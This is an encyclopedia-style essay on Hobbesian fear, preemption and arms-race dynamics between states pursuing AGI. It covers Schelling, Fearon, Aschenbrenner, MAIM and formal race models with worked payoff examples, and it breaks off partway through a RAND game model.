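# Hobbesian fear and preemption in AGI races between states

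## Hobbes's argument from fear, applied to states

Hobbesian fear is fear of what another party could do, whatever it intends. It is named after Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher who argued in 1651 that people with no government over them would end up at war even if most of them wanted only to be safe. Writers on international relations later applied the argument to states, which have no government over them either. In the past decade or so, some strategists have extended it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. They expect great powers, chiefly the United States and China, to race to build such systems or to attack each other's attempts, because each fears what the other could do with them, even if neither wants conquest.

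### The argument in *Leviathan*

In chapter 13 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes starts from the claim that people are roughly equal in their power to harm each other. They differ in strength and wit, but even the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Equal ability gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Anyone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others to join forces to take it, perhaps along with the owner's life or liberty. The invader then faces the same danger from another invader.

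The other premise is that no common power protects the parties from one another, which is the defining condition of Hobbes's state of nature. Promises do little to help there, because in his view they bind people only through fear of the consequences of breaking them.

Hobbes finds three causes of quarrel in this condition. Competition makes people invade for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation. The argument about AGI depends mostly on distrust, which Hobbes says leaves "no way for any man to secure himself so reasonable as anticipation". Anticipation here means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until no other power is great enough to be a threat.

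Hobbes argues that even someone who wants only security has reason to do this, because a few people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires. Others would gladly live within modest bounds, but they will not last long if they only defend themselves while the conquerors grow, so they have to increase their own power too. The argument therefore needs some aggressors, but not many. War in Hobbes's sense also does not require constant fighting. He compares it to foul weather, which is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a shower or two.

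### From persons to states

Hobbes himself applied this argument to states. As evidence that people without a common power are at war, he pointed to kings, who face one another like gladiators, with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. In *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981), the international relations scholar Hedley Bull concluded that everything Hobbes wrote about individuals in the state of nature may be read as a description of states. Bull also stressed that this fear is a rational expectation of future insecurity rather than panic. It can cause preventive as well as defensive wars.

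The historian Herbert Butterfield gave this fear its modern name, "Hobbesian fear". In *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), he argued that once passions have cooled, historians often find "a terrible predicament" behind a war that each side blamed on the other's wickedness. According to *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026), an essay on the site QOSHE, he reasoned that Hobbesian fear hides peaceful intentions, so even states anxious to avoid a war come to think it inevitable.

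Butterfield thought the war rests on a misunderstanding, although he doubted that statesmen could ever clear it up. Bull reads Hobbes as describing a genuine clash, because two states that each seek safety through superior power cannot both be superior, however well they understand each other. An AGI race could be of either kind. Better information about a rival's plans would help if the race rests on a misunderstanding, but much less if each side really did need to be ahead.

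The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this fear as a problem of strategy in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). He wrote it for the RAND Corporation, a US defence think tank, and it later became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot first because he suspects that the other is about to shoot for the same reason.

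### The trap as a game

Writers now call this a Hobbesian trap, in which two parties attack because each fears that the other will, even though both prefer peace. A game with two moves can model it. Suppose the numbers below give the outcomes for one state, with peace set at zero, and are the same for its rival.

| | Rival waits | Rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **State waits** | 0 | −10 |
| **State strikes** | −2 | −6 |

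The state would wait if it were sure that its rival would wait, since 0 is better than −2, and strike if it were sure that its rival would strike, since −6 is better than −10. Let *p* be the chance that the rival strikes. The expected payoff is then −2(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or −2 − 4*p*, for striking and −10*p* for waiting, so striking is better when *p* exceeds one third. Schelling states the general rule by comparing two mistakes. Here, attacking a rival that would have waited leaves the state 2 worse off, and waiting for a rival that attacks leaves it 4 worse off, so it should strike when the odds of attack exceed 2 to 4.

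People often confuse this game with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does. The table would show a prisoner's dilemma if a surprise attack on a waiting rival brought +2 instead of −2. The philosophers John Rawls and David Gauthier described Hobbes's state of nature as a prisoner's dilemma. Schaefer and Sohn object in *Unravelling into war* (2021) that this reading leaves out fear, since a player who gains by attacking in any case has no need to wonder about the other's intentions. It also leaves out the people who, in Hobbes's account, would be content with peace.

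Baliga and Sjöström point out in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that talking beforehand can help players in a Hobbesian trap but is useless in a prisoner's dilemma. They add that a large advantage from striking first tends to turn the trap into a prisoner's dilemma, which makes the problem one of deterrence. Whether reassurance could calm an AGI race therefore depends on how much a state would gain by winning against a rival that held back.

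The trap by itself does not predict war, because both sides waiting is also a stable outcome. Something has to push the expected chance of attack past the threshold. Schelling tested whether mutual suspicion could do this alone. He gave each player a fixed chance of attacking irrationally or by accident and assumed that both knew these chances. Suspicion then did not compound. His players still held back when the chance was 20 per cent on each side, and both attacked at once when it was 80 per cent. A spiral appeared only when he assumed that frightened people become more likely to shoot without deciding to.

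*The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) shows how a spiral can arise among fully rational governments whose costs of attacking differ, when each knows its own cost but not its rival's. Suppose that the cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 8, that attacking a waiting rival brings a gain of 0.4, and that waiting while the rival attacks brings a loss of 10. Only the 5 per cent of governments with a cost below 0.4 would attack a rival they knew to be peaceful. But a 5 per cent chance of facing such a government makes attack worthwhile for every government with a cost below 0.88, or 11 per cent of them. An 11 per cent chance makes it worthwhile for 18 per cent, then for 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 per cent, until no government is left waiting. Two governments with no wish to fight will therefore attack each other, because each knows that the other is reasoning in the same way.

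The result is fragile, however, because it holds only if no government would rather suffer an attack than launch one. If costs range up to 12, some governments will wait even when they expect to be attacked, and the fear stops spreading once about 17 per cent of governments would attack. Fear also spreads only if governments vary by many degrees in their willingness to fight. Baliga and Sjöström note that in an earlier model with only two kinds of state, greedy and security-seeking, a few greedy states gave the others no reason to arm.

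Talk can also break the chain if governments that would attack in any case are rare enough. In Baliga and Sjöström's equilibrium, governments in the middle of the range announce that they are hawks, because they care most about learning what the rival will do. Two self-declared hawks then leave each other alone. Because the middle group has identified itself, governments that did not call themselves hawks can mostly trust each other, although a few of them would attack in any case.

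### Preemption, prevention and two kinds of anticipation

Schelling's householder is considering a preemptive attack, one made in the belief that the enemy is about to attack. A state makes a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming too strong later.

The outbreak of the First World War is a standard case of preemption. Germany's war plan required defeating France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. When Russia mobilised in July 1914, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the mobilisation was not aimed at Germany. Baliga and Sjöström use this case but warn that historians will always disagree about such motives.

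The United States considered a preventive attack on China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about action against the programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study the next year found that a small Chinese arsenal would change little, because American superiority would still deter Beijing from using it. An attack might miss some facilities and would at best delay the programme by a few years, while doing serious political damage and risking a wider war. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack alone. They kept the option open in case fighting with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

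American officials feared a Chinese bomb but did not attack, so fear of a rising rival was not enough to produce an attack. They expected a limited loss if China got the bomb, and an attack would not have removed the danger permanently. Anyone who predicts a preventive attack on an AGI project has to explain why a government would judge these two points differently.

In an AGI race, Hobbes's "anticipation" can mean that a state tries to build AGI first, so that no rival can threaten it, or that it tries to stop a rival by sabotage or force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, distinguish the two. They think the mere possibility of world dominance for the winner could set off an intense arms race, but they see reasons to doubt that states would go to war to prevent that dominance, including that the two leading countries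 both have nuclear weapons. Formal models of AI races, from 2016 onward, deal with building AGI first, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), proposed in 2025, deals with stopping a rival. MAIM is a form of deterrence in which states expect rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

Fear should produce racing more easily than attack, because racing against a peaceful rival is a less harmful mistake than attacking one. If the −2 in the table becomes −0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the threshold falls from one third to one ninth. So evidence that governments are racing is weak evidence that they would also attack. Racing and attack can still make each other more likely, since a state that races gives its rival a stronger reason to stop it.

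### How far states resemble persons

Hobbes limited the comparison between states and individuals. He wrote that sovereigns' posture of war does not bring the misery that individuals suffer without government, because sovereigns protect the industry of their subjects. People in a hostile world of states can still farm, trade and grow old. Bull notes that Hobbes accordingly never proposed that sovereigns should escape their condition by submitting to a world government.

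Bull thought a deeper difficulty was that states are much harder to destroy than people. A person has to sleep and can be killed with one blow, whereas a state can keep a permanent guard. War, as the Prussian strategist Carl von Clausewitz observed, had always been a series of blows with time to reconsider between them, and even a defeated state might recover. Great powers are also safer than small ones, and islands have often been safer than countries with long land borders. Hobbes's starting point, that the weakest can kill the strongest, does not hold among states.

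Charles Beitz, in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1999 edition), rejects the Hobbesian picture of world politics as empirically inaccurate. He argues that the analogy between states and individuals in the state of nature would work only if states were the only actors that count, had roughly equal power, ran their internal affairs independently of one another, and had no reason to expect others to keep to common rules without an enforcer. He finds that none of these conditions holds. Trade and finance tie states together, and states follow many rules that nobody enforces. There are also far fewer states than people, and they meet the same rivals for decades, so they have a reason to keep agreements and a record by which to judge each other.

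These objections are strong against the claim that states are always in Hobbes's condition, but weaker against the claim that a particular technology could put them there. If a rival could end a state's independence in one stroke, that state would be as exposed as Hobbes's sleeper, and its trade and treaties would give it little protection.

Bull considered this reply in the case of nuclear weapons, which do allow something like a single fatal blow. He answered that they had not had the effect Hobbes's logic suggests. Many states still had no nuclear weapons, so the inequality persisted, and the superpowers' shared fear of death encouraged restraint and arms control. Their vulnerability to each other made anarchy more tolerable, because each could still destroy the other after absorbing an attack.

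The reply therefore needs a technology that would take away the victim's power to retaliate, not just a dangerous one. Such a technology would also upset Hobbes's argument, since whoever held it would no longer be anyone's equal. The sides would be roughly equal only before anyone had it, while each still had a fair hope of getting it first. Anticipation would look most reasonable during that period. Writers on AI call a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival a "decisive strategic advantage."

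## Decisive strategic advantage as the object of fear

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014) as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would let its holder dominate the world. This is a much higher standard than military superiority, because a state that could destroy any rival but would lose its own cities in return would not meet it. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a stricter definition that requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents.

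The years when only the United States had atomic bombs show how hard it is to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on the book, one participant suggested that Washington could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. If that is right, even a monopoly on atomic bombs did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage.

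*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, separates two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. "Subnuclear dominance" would give it sweeping superiority without disabling its rival's nuclear deterrent. This might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or from a new generation of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to the holder's will. It would require something like the ability to find and destroy every missile submarine, or a missile defence that nothing could penetrate. Only a strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

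### Aschenbrenner's case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner this kind of dominance. He pictures billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, working day and night. If they turned to weapons research, they could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

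Aschenbrenner cites the 1991 Gulf War as evidence of what such a lead would do. He puts the US-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner credits guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, none of them "godlike". He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. This fits his tenfold speed-up, which would make two or three years worth 20 or 30.

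He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear forces. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across a border to sabotage missiles. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming warhead. If AI went from human level to far beyond it very quickly, he thinks a lead of only months might be enough to gain this advantage, perhaps through hacking alone.

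The Gulf War supports only part of this argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The war illustrates subnuclear dominance, while the claim that a lead could also defeat nuclear forces rests on technologies that nobody has built. The coalition had also spent years manufacturing its weapons and training with them, and a state with a two-year lead in designs would still have to do both. Aschenbrenner expects automated factories to help, but accepts that unknown frictions could slow the process.

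The advantage would also have to arrive suddenly. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that if superintelligence improved a state's capabilities only gradually, others could build their own and keep rough parity. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a rival could catch up by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. Aschenbrenner expects China to steal what it needs from American laboratories unless they become far more secure.

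### Why a lasting advantage gives a motive to attack early

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why a state that expects its rival to pull ahead might attack. War is costly, so in Fearon's model there is always some peaceful division of the prize that both sides prefer to fighting. But the rising state has a commitment problem, because it cannot bind itself to respect that division later. Once it is stronger, it will demand more, and its rival will have to give way.

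The declining state in this account fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, rather than a future attack. Each side also understands the other's aims perfectly, so the problem resembles the genuine clash that Bull found in Hobbes more than Butterfield's tragic misunderstanding. Inspections and reassurance would not solve it, but Fearon notes that the rising state could solve it by giving away or limiting the sources of its new strength, if such a transfer is possible.

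In the model, two states divide a prize in every period. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period on. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of war, and let *δ*, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Attacking now pays for the declining state when

*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

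A large and sudden shift in power increases the left side, and concern for the long run reduces the right side. The formula assumes that the rising state will still have to leave its rival something, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage could take everything.

To work out that extreme case, suppose there are ten rounds with a prize of 1 in each, and the winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning now and will get nothing once its rival has the advantage. War now is worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, minus its cost. If the state waits, the most its rival can offer is the first round's prize of 1, because the state can't rely on promises about later rounds. It therefore does better by fighting if war costs it less than 5, half the value of everything in dispute.

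Expected nuclear retaliation reverses this result. Suppose the fighting itself lowers a state's payoff by 2, retaliation would lower it by a further 100, and the probability of retaliation is *q*. War is then worth 4 − 100*q*, which beats waiting only if *q* is below 3 per cent. At 10 per cent, war is worth −6. Retaliation would come from the arsenal the rival has today, so a government could be convinced that superintelligence will one day neutralise every deterrent and still find a war to prevent it far too dangerous.

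The declining state's own arsenal also matters. If its weapons would survive the rival's breakthrough and secure it half the prize in each later round, waiting is worth up to 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5. War is then the better choice only if the losses from fighting are below 0.5.

Fearon's historical evidence for the mechanism is mixed. German leaders accepted a serious risk of war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not have credibly promised to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. But the German leaders also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. Fearon concludes that the preventive motive probably made war more likely in combination with other causes.

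### Fearon's objection

Thirty years later Fearon argued that AGI is unlikely to give anyone such an advantage over a nuclear power. His chapter, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He starts from the fact that a nuclear state can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States, despite its enormous superiority, has not been able to force it to give up its nuclear programme. By the same reasoning, a country that used AGI to multiply its wealth or perfect its drones still could not safely conquer a nuclear rival.

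To change this, AGI would have to make possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would all have to succeed, and even 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9 per cent reliable, would all succeed only 37 per cent of the time. An attacker could build in backups but could not test the whole operation against the real enemy, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success.

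The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder. It can deploy more decoys and choose routes or targets at random, so that no intelligence could predict them without more information. It can disconnect its command systems from outside networks (an "air gap") and protect the necessary radio links with codes printed on paper. Even if the attacker disabled those systems, the effect would be temporary unless it followed up with physical strikes or overthrew the government.

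Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and decoys can overwhelm the sensors that track missiles. Even if a defence stopped every missile, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as traffickers do with drugs, or release underwater drones near its enemy's ports. Russia has already developed a nuclear-powered torpedo, Poseidon, apparently in part because it was concerned about American missile defences.

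Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he finds this fanciful. He also accepts that AGI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, and that efforts to restore deterrence could create their own dangers. He thinks a planned attack would remain unlikely, but that mutual fear in a crisis could become more dangerous.

Fearon's argument is strongest when the defender has time to respond. Decoys and air gaps do not require AGI, so a worried government could start on them now, but new submarines and delivery systems take years. Aschenbrenner's scenario, in which a lead becomes decisive within months, is therefore the hardest for Fearon to answer. The attacker would also have the least time to build and test anything in that scenario.

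### Whether belief is enough

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AGI, and that these beliefs matter more for stability than the facts. A government that wrongly expected to lose its deterrent could still attack to prevent that. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack. Such mistakes are easy to make because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and because tests of its abilities are imprecise.

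Every number in the worked example is a leader's estimate, so a false belief that waiting is worth only 1 has the same effect as a true one. But beliefs can also restrain leaders. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for now, which lowers the risk of preventive war. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting that China would put it to better use. The claim that perception is enough therefore needs evidence about what particular governments believe, since they may not share the fears of strategists who write about AI.

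Rendall and colleagues give Fearon a more fundamental reply when they discuss whether people could lose control of AI. Fearon had asked how anyone could usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond what people can now conceive. They answer that a threat need not be improbable just because it is hard to conceive of, and give the example of viruses before modern medicine. They also compare people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

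This is a good reply to anyone who infers safety from being unable to imagine a threat, but Fearon's case about nuclear weapons depends mostly on limits that he thinks would apply to any intelligence, such as missing information and the impossibility of a realistic test. The reply also gives no reason to assign any particular probability. An unlimited threat would also be a poor argument for racing because, as Fearon observes, if AGI could confer any power that physics allows, no safeguard would be strong enough to trust even one's own government with it.

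### Evidence on speed and lead in late 2026

AI is improving fast at the kind of work that Aschenbrenner expects it to take over. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Their measure, the "time horizon", is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. On largely software tasks, it was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse on work that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

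OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows similar unevenness inside a leading company. In October the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

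METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The American lead over China is smaller than Aschenbrenner's one to three years. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are some months behind the strongest public American ones, although laboratories may have better unreleased models. At the tenfold speed-up in his scenario, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary military progress. It would need a fortyfold speed-up to match the coalition's 20-year lead over Iraq.

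METR's estimate of a doubling concerns AI capabilities, and nobody has shown a comparable acceleration in weapons. The tasks in these studies do not include tracking submarines, manufacturing interceptors or training an army to use them. An AI system could therefore do very well on every task while its owner remained as vulnerable to nuclear retaliation as before.

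## Racing as a response to fear

A state that fears what a rival could do with AGI may try to build it first. But safety work takes time, so a state that hurries is more likely to build something it cannot control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this trade-off, and later models of AI races build on it.

### A race in which safety costs speed

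In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race, and a team gains little by reducing safety.

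In the model, every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A state that fears what a rival could do with AGI has a high *e* even if it feels no hostility.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. It also costs *ε*/*n*, which is the extra risk of disaster multiplied by the chance that the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

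*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

This applies when *μ* is below *en*. Above that, cutting corners does not pay and every team chooses total safety.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety depends on its lead, Δ, over the second team. To catch a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to *s* − Δ, and its expected payoff would also be *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so if the leader were any safer than that, the second team would do better by trying to overtake it. With *e* = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the chance of disaster is 70 per cent.

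The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| ***e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| ***e* = 1, *μ* = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Halving enmity removes the risk when teams know nothing, but lowers it by only 11 percentage points when each knows its own capability. Making rivals less afraid of each other's success therefore reduces the risk. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Merging would usually also lower the risk by reducing the number of teams. With five teams and both *e* and *μ* at 1, the risk is at least 80 per cent in all three cases.

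### Whether more information makes a race safer

In this model, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that does not know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has less reason to take risks. Moving from private information, where teams know only their own capability, to public information, where they know everyone's, can raise the risk further, as in the bottom row of the table. With private information, a reckless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, but with public information, two strong teams will also take risks if they find that they are level.

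The middle row shows the opposite effect. At *e* = 0.5, a team that can see it leads by more than 0.5 can choose total safety without losing the race, and leads that large occur a quarter of the time. A team that cannot see its rival has to allow for a close race, so even the strongest possible team chooses a safety level of only 0.67.

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments cannot tell how far their rivals have got and assume the worst (*Racing Toward Clarity*, in Kreps et al., 2025). She compares it to the years 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through repeated crises. She thinks a faster race could be safer if governments could follow each other's progress through signs such as published evaluations and the amount of computing power in use.

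Kreps worries about wars that start from misjudgement, while Armstrong and colleagues worry about accidents that follow from neglecting safety. Both could be right. If two states learned that they were level in the race, each might stop worrying that the other was about to dominate it, but also cut its safety work to get ahead.

Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so going faster could remove many years of uncertainty. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who wrote another chapter in the same collection, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the period of uncertainty is already short, and going faster would shorten it only slightly. He also thinks companies are already cutting corners,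 because they typically give outside testers a few days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better safety procedures explain part of the change.

The 2013 model cannot be used to compare the risk of war with the risk of an accident, because its players cannot attack or sabotage each other. They are "teams" rather than states, with no armies or nuclear weapons, and they cannot drop out of the race. Armstrong and colleagues also exclude enmity above 1, which would describe a state that preferred a disaster to a rival's victory. The model therefore omits the most fearful players, who would have the strongest motive for sabotage.

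### Aschenbrenner's plan for a two-year lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be dangerous. He wants the United States to get far enough ahead that it can slow down without losing its lead.

His first premise is that safety will require spare time. Once AI starts to improve itself rapidly, he thinks developers may need to pause for six months or move much of their computing power to safety research. A country with a lead of only two months could not do this, because fear of China's progress would keep it developing AI as fast as possible.

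He then argues that a treaty could not provide the time, because "breakout" would be too easy. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could safely agree to reduce their arsenals, since each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating and building some more. If a lead of a few months in AI is decisive, a state could win by secretly starting a crash programme. Each side would be tempted to do so, and would expect the other to be tempted too.

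He concludes that the United States and its allies should build a lead of about two years, above all by preventing China from stealing their research. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China a deal. They would promise not to interfere in its affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on who could have the technology.

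Aschenbrenner warns that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". He expects rivals to have a strong motive to disable the leader's computing clusters during the limited period before it pulls away for good. He hopes the deal would prevent such last-ditch attacks.

The deal's timing is a serious weakness because China would receive the offer just when it had become clear that China was going to lose, which is when a preventive attack would look most attractive. China would also have little reason to believe the promise, because of the commitment problem. It could trust an earlier deal more, since it would still have the means to respond if the United States broke it, but Aschenbrenner's argument about breakout rules out an earlier deal.

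### Whether racing defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use these assumptions to argue against racing. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and want above all to survive, then China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not realise what was at stake, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. It could try to keep its project secret, but enormous data centres are hard to hide. Otherwise it would have to rely on China expecting to win. China would expect that only in a close race, which would leave the United States none of the spare time that Aschenbrenner wants.

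They also describe dangers that would remain even if the race did not lead to war. The sudden progress that would make a lead decisive would also make AI harder for people to control. A system that could defeat foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it the means to seize power at home, so winning the race might not protect democracy in the United States.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, which has the same structure as the Hobbesian trap, with racing in place of attack. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two numbers.) If *r* is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10*r* on average and racing is worth 2*r* + (1 − *r*), or 1 + *r*. Holding back is better whenever *r* is above one ninth, and even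 weak inspections could give a state that much confidence.

Another of their examples requires far more trust. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of any superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. Katzke and Futerman accept that a state concerned with survival would go ahead. By the same reasoning, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build one. Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect inspections would be enough therefore depends on mutual restraint being worth far more than any other outcome.

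In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from payoffs a supporter of racing might assume. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0, which makes a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers. Even if researchers learned to make AI do what its developers intend, people could misuse it, start a preventive war over it or gradually hand power to it. Racing also makes that technical problem harder, because if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems.

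Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not get a decisive advantage. Racing now does no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it still does better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. These payoffs do not yet favour restraint, so the case for it also depends on the claim that a state can influence what its rival does. If the US races, it could convince China to race too, whereas American restraint would leave room for agreements or deterrence. They take no position on what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

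### Three later models

Later models differ on whether the danger of catastrophe can stop a race, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how much of that danger a state avoids by holding back.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, assumes that it avoids none. Two players are each ready to deploy an AGI that will work with probability *π*. If it works, the player that deployed it gets its value, *V*, and the other gets nothing. If it fails, both suffer the same loss, *D*. With an investment cost of *I*, the expected payoffs are:

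- for the player that deploys: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- for the other player: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares deploying with letting the rival deploy. A player will deploy if *V* exceeds *I*/*π*, however large *D* is. But deployment has a positive expected value only if *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". If *π* = 0.5, *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, it runs from 2 to 102. Doubling *D* raises the upper limit to 202 but doesn't deter deployment, because the lower limit stays at 2. Fear of a catastrophe can even speed up the race if each player thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, because deploying first then seems to protect everyone.

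The result depends on the assumption that if one player does not deploy, its rival will. This leaves out the possibility that both wait and do more safety research. Tan means the model to describe a race already under way, and it may fit the last stage of one, but it does not show that states have to start racing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, include the possibility of joint restraint. In their model, which they developed at RAND, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*. Accelerating is the best choice whatever the rival does when

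(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

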